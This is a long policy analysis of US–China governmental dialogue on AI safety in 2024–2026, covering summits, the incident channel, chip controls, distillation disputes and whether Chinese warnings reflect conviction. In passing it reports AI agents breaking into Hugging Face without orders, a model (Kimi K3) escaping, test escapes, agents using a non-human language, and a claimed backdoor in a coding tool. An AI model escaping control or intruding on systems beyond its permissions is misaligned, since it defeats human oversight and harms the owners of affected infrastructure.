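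At the UN, China has worked mainly on capacity-building, which means providing training, equipment and expertise to countries that lack them. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject in July 2024 and then founded a "Group of Friends" with Zambia. More than 70 countries and international organisations attended the group's second meeting in May 2025, according to AI Safety in China (2025). That month the Chinese Foreign Ministry also brought representatives of 35 developing countries to Tsinghua for a workshop.

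Other governments seem to want what China has proposed, which is a reason not to dismiss it as a way to win votes while avoiding the subject of catastrophe. All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, and the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. The UN's new scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent, so it isn't surprising that governments with almost no computing power ask about access before they ask about losing control of AI.

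The UN's weakness is that it moves slowly. The Global Dialogue doesn't meet again until May 2027, and so far it has no mandate to meet after that. Amodei thinks a disaster could be possible in 6 to 12 months, and that window will already have begun by May. The scientific panel's co-chairs also decided not to recommend any policies.

The United States sent only working-level officials to Geneva. It has been building its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supply chains for chips and AI, and the group had 24 signatories by the end of June. Some countries deal with both China and the United States. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June, and its president attended the World AI Conference in July.

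### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and a dialogue with Britain

In November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the difficulty of keeping such models aligned with human intentions. China's government endorsed this warning more than two and a half years before Xi spoke of loss of control.

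Britain organised the Bletchley summit and led the drafting of its declaration, which committed China and the other signatories only to further research and discussion. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China agreed to test models before release. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministers' statement, which went further on thresholds for severe risk. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, Britain partly because it thought the text did too little on national security.

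China and Britain held their first government dialogue on AI in Beijing on May 20, 2025. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led a delegation that included the NDRC, MIIT, the CAC and the science ministry. Chris Jones, a science and technology director at the Foreign Office, led the British side. The officials present could have seriously discussed severe risks, but the Chinese readout mentions only "healthy, safe, and orderly development", help for developing countries and further exchanges. Britain had not published a readout when AI Safety in China covered the meeting shortly afterwards. Days before the meeting, China's ambassador in London supported risk testing but complained that some people in Britain applied the idea of national security too broadly.

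### Geneva and the nuclear statement

At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI between the United States and China, according to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The two delegations met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology officials, led the American side. China's delegation included officials from its main AI ministries, but its leader, Yang Tao, was the diplomat in charge of relations with North America and Oceania. The Americans came to discuss the risks of advanced AI and also raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for further talks.

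On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, which makes it the clearest commitment on AI that China and the United States have made to each other. But it covers only the decision itself. AI may still help detect an incoming missile or advise a president on how to respond, and a leader with ten minutes to act on a false alarm from such a system would have little real control. Neither country can check what the other has built.

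Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has suggested building on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia. He also wants China and the United States to agree on more detailed red lines, since he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports his proposal and credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement. After Lima, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

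### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and the main official summaries do not mention AI. It is absent from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and from the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), the foreign minister's long account the next day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry, but not AI.

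On May 19 Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in reply to a question that the Chinese and US presidents held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China announced no such aim. Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18.

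Anthropic's Claude Mythos probably helped restart the talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected Mythos was American hype or an excuse to deny China access. They then worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. That gave Beijing a practical reason to discuss misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

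### Washington, September 2026

The first session took place during trade talks on September 20–23, just before Xi arrived in Washington. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, also lead the AI dialogue, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The ministry called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, which does not count the earlier talks in Geneva (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

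He Lifeng far outranks Yang Tao, so he is better able to make Chinese ministries carry out whatever he agrees to. But he and Bessent also bargain over tariffs and technology, and either of them could trade a safety measure for something else.

The presidents met on September 24, and this time the official texts largely agree. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange by the end of November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They differed over whether they had agreed to rename the technology. The White House reported an agreement to call it "super intelligence", or SI. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when only the American side reports a Chinese commitment.

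The American government was also wary of promising too much. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### What is an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, explains why the two countries need one. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders, as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Xiao Qian had raised the same danger in May.

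The channel can work only if the governments decide when to use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they have not made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count, and who would communicate for each side. Washington had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Those would cover an attack on a power grid but perhaps not a model that escapes from a test and does no damage, although a warning about the escape would be more useful.

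Another problem is that a government can only report what it knows, and companies in both countries may hesitate to disclose incidents. China's incident reporting rules may give Beijing something to share, but it is unclear whether it would tell Washington about an embarrassing failure at a leading Chinese company.

Bessent's list of subjects was close to the safety researchers' list. After the September session, he told CNBC that he wanted a common understanding of runaway agents and of non-state actors, especially in cyberspace, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reports. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

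### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The claim that attracted most attention came after the talks, on November 20, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the American broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general. In that account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains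 under human control".

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to launching a major military operation. The first wording would require a person to be involved each time a drone chose a target, while the last would let a general order an attack and leave every later choice to machines.

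Xi may well have said something close to what Bessent reported, since China had accepted the nuclear statement in writing. But an army could not turn Bessent's remarks into orders. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's advice unless someone defines which decisions people must make.

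After returning, Trump claimed that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence might be "too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He was under pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. In Shenzhen he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). That warning is compatible with joint guardrails if he objects mainly to global rules and not to a deal with Xi. In that case the two presidents would want different things from diplomacy, since China keeps asking for rules that every country helps to write.

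| Meeting in 2026 | Both sides report | Only the American side reports | Only the Chinese side reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Plans for talks on AI, in remarks outside the main summaries | The aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Nothing specific |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, another exchange by the end of November, an incident channel | An agreement to say "super intelligence" | That it merely "respects" the American term |
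| Shenzhen, November | That AI came up | Humans in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Xi's call to prevent AI security risks together |

The next session of the dialogue was due on November 27. Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported that both governments had confirmed the date and were discussing the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned.

### Chips and distillation

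Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is still the best China can buy with a licence. Trump said on his return that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

Bessent insists that the military understanding has nothing to do with this competition. But he also told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes this can agree to a hotline, but will find it hard to accept any limit that might let China catch up. But Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead also gives him more freedom to approve talks, though Chan considers anything like an arms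 control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If the gap closes, Trump may become less willing to talk just when an agreement would matter most.

Xi put the Chinese objection mildly in September, when he told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was blunter, writing that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone, though she would welcome exchanges on testing and incident reports. Although China complains about chips, Beijing itself slowed purchases of the H200, partly because security officials feared dependence on American technology, and Bessent says Chinese orders have been few.

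The two governments could also disagree about how to treat distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. On September 8, less than two weeks before the first session of the dialogue, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using it to copy American models on an "industrial scale." Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Washington could call a large copying campaign an AI incident and complain about it through the new channel, while Beijing might consider it an ordinary commercial dispute.

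The accusation also makes joint testing harder. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, testers ask it thousands of questions and keep the answers, much as a company does when it distils a model. An American laboratory that already suspects Chinese companies of theft is unlikely to give a Chinese state institute that kind of access. American testers don't need a Chinese company's permission to test most leading Chinese models, because those models are open-weight.

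Bessent's "best practices" would require the two countries to exchange only test methods, which is easier than exchanging access to models. Paul Triolo has suggested also letting China use the most advanced American models to protect its critical infrastructure. That would directly address Beijing's fear about Mythos, but China could also use the models to find flaws in American networks. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the competitive value they place on AI makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

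### Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14–15. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

The summit itself is unlikely to produce much on AI, because the United States is the host and has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had stripped the agenda of much of its substance and saw the event largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Trump and Xi could use their meeting to define an incident, or to put Bessent's military agreement in writing. They also have to deal with tariffs, including a trade truce that Bessent says they extended only until about January 10.

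## Do the statements show conviction or strategy?

A warning about AI can be sincere and still useful to the person who gives it. Analysts disagree about whether sincerity or usefulness matters more in China's case. Some read the warnings as a sign of growing alarm. Others read them as a way to resist American dominance, an extension of Party censorship, or the opinions of a few experts whom the leadership can ignore.

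### The case for each reading

MIRI presents Chinese statements since 2017 as consistent evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. But in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, Matt Sheehan said that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it. In September 2025 he had asked people involved in version 2.0 of TC260's Framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They told him the subject was on the agenda, but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. They would probably have sounded more confident if they had been trying to impress a foreign analyst.

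Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration, thinks Beijing sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap in AI, Domino Theory reports. The 2024 Geneva meeting supports his view, since China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the subject a "cold shoulder" and later became more receptive, partly because it saw little downside in talking.

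Chen Yixin's essay also fits McGuire's view. Taiwan's *United Daily News* reports that the fourth of his six risks was countries using their lead in AI, and the language of national security, to hold others back. He put it ahead of AI's effects on social order and on warfare.

Kyle Chan and Channing Lee argue that "control" mostly means political control. Chan writes that Chinese policymakers worry about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and unrest that could topple the Party. He thinks they seem to share Chinese companies' belief that runaway AI self-improvement is a long way off, because China has less computing power and slower progress.

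Sheehan describes Chinese internet policy as a sequence of "control, harness, govern", in which officials first restrict speech on a new technology, then spread it through the economy, and only later deal with its wider damage. He dates the control phase for AI to 2021–2023 and thinks the last phase is just beginning. If he is right, the early focus on censorship is weak evidence of what regulators will care about in a few years.

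The World Internet Conference's official summaries left out its experts' warnings, which supports Lee's point that the people worried about catastrophe have little authority. But such experts can gain influence. According to ChinaTalk, Chan compares AI safety to Chinese climate policy a decade ago and argues that Beijing will act seriously once it sees the problem as a domestic priority.

These readings are compatible if different institutions have different motives. The Ministry of State Security can care mainly about political control while a laboratory in Shanghai worries about deceptive models, and the Foreign Ministry can use both concerns when it argues about chips.

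One person can also hold several of these views. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, lists loss of control among the risks of large models. Li writes that a single country has almost no room for error, and suggests that China and the United States work through extreme scenarios together. In the same essay, Li says cooperation depends partly on Washington giving up zero-sum thinking. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy, but calls the cyber, biological and chemical risks real.

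Fear of AI can even strengthen the grievance. An official who believes Mythos could break into China's power grid has more reason to resent an American company for withholding it.

### Four tests

Nobody can observe a speaker's motives directly, but warnings made only for show should differ from sincere ones in where people give them, what speakers lose by giving them, who repeats them and what happens afterward.

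Pekingnology reports that Xue Lan discussed the risks of AI in an interview with the *People's Daily* at the end of July 2026. A warning meant only for foreigners wouldn't need to appear in Chinese, which suggests that his was also meant for readers in China. This is weak evidence of conviction, because the interview was also about China's responsibility in global governance, and a government may want its own citizens to think it responsible.

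A harder test is whether people say things that could hurt their own careers or interests. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in a Chinese academic journal that the State Council should have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of especially dangerous AI. Concordia AI reports that he cited scientists' warnings about superintelligence and rejected the idea of developing first and regulating later. He was asking for restraints on Chinese companies when the government was in no hurry to pass an AI law, so he probably took a small professional risk. But he also led the writing of one of the scholars' drafts of such a law and would gain influence if it passed.

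The third test is whether bodies with power repeat the warning. In November 2025 the information office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this was the first central government policy document to highlight the danger. The white paper also covers nuclear, biological and cyber matters, but does not mention AI's dangers in those areas. The office may have singled out chemicals because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on the subject with the international chemical weapons watchdog. If so, it repeated only the part of the experts' warning that also promoted Chinese diplomacy.

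The last test of conviction is whether officials act on what they say. Since Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", they have worked on a mandatory standard for agents and proposed export bans, but China still has little binding law on this danger and relies mostly on guidance. Officials moved faster against an American product. By late July, MIIT had publicly accused Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code of having a backdoor that could send users' locations and identities to remote servers, according to Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Alibaba banned Claude internally after a state database listed the flaw, Xiao Qian writes. Chinese regulators had no comparable response ready when Kimi K3 escaped in August.

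### CAICT ranks loss of control

CAICT's report of November 24, 2025, is unusual because it ranks AI risks. According to ChinAI, its four authors came from CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. They discussed models that resist alignment and AI that develops self-awareness. Their example of self-awareness was AI agents that had talked to each other in a non-human language.

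They proposed setting priorities by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI summarises the results:

| Priority | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already present in current systems (the authors give no examples) | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, and the technology is mature |
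| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in human-level AI | Very severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
| Low | Uses still at the trial stage, or with limited reach | Little threat so far |

A chatbot that leaks data therefore ranks above the loss of human control. That ranking makes sense for a regulator deciding what to inspect next month, but less sense for an irreversible danger, because it may be too late to start preparing once the technology is mature. CAICT partly accepted this point and asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

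The ranking counts against the view that Chinese institutions talk about loss of control only to impress foreigners, since an academy with that aim would have ranked it higher. It counts equally against MIRI's view. Two CAICT officials had signed the much more urgent Shanghai statement in July. They may have disagreed with their colleagues, or found it easier to express alarm in an international setting.

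CAICT's published tests from 2025, on hallucinations and hacking, were consistent with its ranking. CAICT also observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This observation from inside the system supports Lee and Chan.

The ranking may be out of date. It predates Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and by September 2026 TC260's drafters were describing escapes from tests as past events. Under CAICT's own method, such incidents should raise the likelihood assigned to loss of control, and therefore its priority.

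### Yuyuan Tantian's warning

On August 30, 2026, three weeks before the first session of the AI dialogue, Yuyuan Tantian published an essay titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as a frequent channel for official policy thinking.

Its writers said that before any "substantive" talks, Washington had to prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. They described American proposals for control as "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies". According to ChinaTalk's translation, they also complained that the United States treated cheaper and more open Chinese models as threats, and asked for a scientific definition of a real threat that both sides could accept.

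The essay appeared in Chinese on a Chinese platform, but its timing suggests the writers also wanted Washington to read it. They gave up nothing by attacking Anthropic, but equal disclosure rules could burden China, because only half of its leading developers publish any safety results.

Powerful people readily repeat this suspicion. The Korea Times notes that Xi had objected in July to "overstretching the national security concept". Chen made a similar complaint two weeks after the essay.

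Beijing's condition for talks did not hold up as well. The dialogue began on schedule in September, before Trump and six companies had signed even their voluntary accord. Either Beijing dropped its condition or it did not count the session as substantive. On October 1 Yuyuan Tantian quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been short, so the two sides had mainly stated their positions and left specific problems for November.

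That October essay was much friendlier. It drew on interviews with a former OpenAI engineer, a Californian state senator and several researchers, and now described an incident channel and keeping AI away from terrorists as "low-hanging fruit". It called for the two governments to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one failed to report. Those rules would be uncomfortable for Beijing. Kendra Schaefer said on the Trivium China Podcast that she expected China to keep the details of a major AI incident to itself, as it did with COVID-19.

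The account's tone changed with the timing of diplomatic events, which looks like strategy. But both essays contained the demand that China and the United States decide together what counts as a serious risk. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua made a similar point in September, telling *Lianhe Zaobao*, a Singaporean newspaper, that the two sides disagreed about who defines the safety rules and how safety relates to development, not about whether safety was necessary.

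The fear of containment also has a factual basis. In his September essay, Amodei expected that chip controls and the other measures he proposed could significantly widen the American lead within three to five years.

Some Chinese engineers share the distrust without any diplomatic reason to express it. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog in September that a few companies might end up controlling the most advanced AI while everyone else had only weak models. He particularly feared Anthropic and compared its control of such AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found that the Chinese reaction to the post online was overwhelmingly supportive. Liu's fears about what powerful AI could do to society concerned who would own it rather than whether it would escape human control.

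### Selection and translation

Foreign collections of quotations can make Chinese officials sound more alarmed, or more cooperative, than they are. MIRI took most of its quotations from remarks to the UN, Davos and other international audiences, or from English-language publications. It quoted Xi's demand for human control but not his complaint about national security. A critic could compile an equally one-sided collection from Chen's essay and the rules on chatbot content.

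Questions can skew the record too, because a polite answer to a question about catastrophe may later be included in a collection of warnings. The October essay reports that Americans in unofficial dialogues kept asking whether Chinese companies, experts and ordinary people feared that AI might one day control humans. According to the essay, the Americans were asking about devastating catastrophes, while their Chinese counterparts cared about specific risks in everyday use.

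Translation adds to the uncertainty. The newsletter Sinocism translated Yuyuan Tantian as asking for a line between competition and genuine "security" threats. ChinaTalk preferred "safety", because Yuyuan Tantian complains in the same passage that American companies put their rivals on the "unsafe" side of the line. The writers seem to be rejecting accusations about spying and national defence if the word is "security", but challenging the Western idea of AI safety itself if it is "safety". Similarly, some readers took the *Qiushi* article's "intelligence explosion" to mean only a "burst".

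Xiao Qian's August article in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* changed in the other direction. The English version lists misuse "by nonstate actors" as the first area for cooperation. The Chinese version on her centre's website refers only to "misuse of AI technology", which could include misuse by a government. American and Chinese officials reading different versions could therefore both endorse the article but expect talks on different subjects.

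### The same tests for Americans

Amodei wrote for readers at home, and Anthropic delayed a training run, so he does fairly well on audience and cost. But his plan would also set Chinese competitors back a great deal. Fudan University's AI governance centre argues that Anthropic has built a safety narrative that strengthens its market position, much as American critics say Beijing uses safety to get chips. Amodei does badly on the third test, because Trump rejected a slowdown.

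The Trump administration sounds more worried in private than in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the administration was discussing guardrails with China while Trump publicly rejected them. Gewirtz recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety before Mythos changed the mood.

The administration's actions are stronger than its language suggests. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes a forceful, if nominally "voluntary", system for reviewing models before release. But according to Yuyuan Tantian, officials weakened the order, cutting the government's access before a model's release from 90 days in an early version to 30 in the final one.
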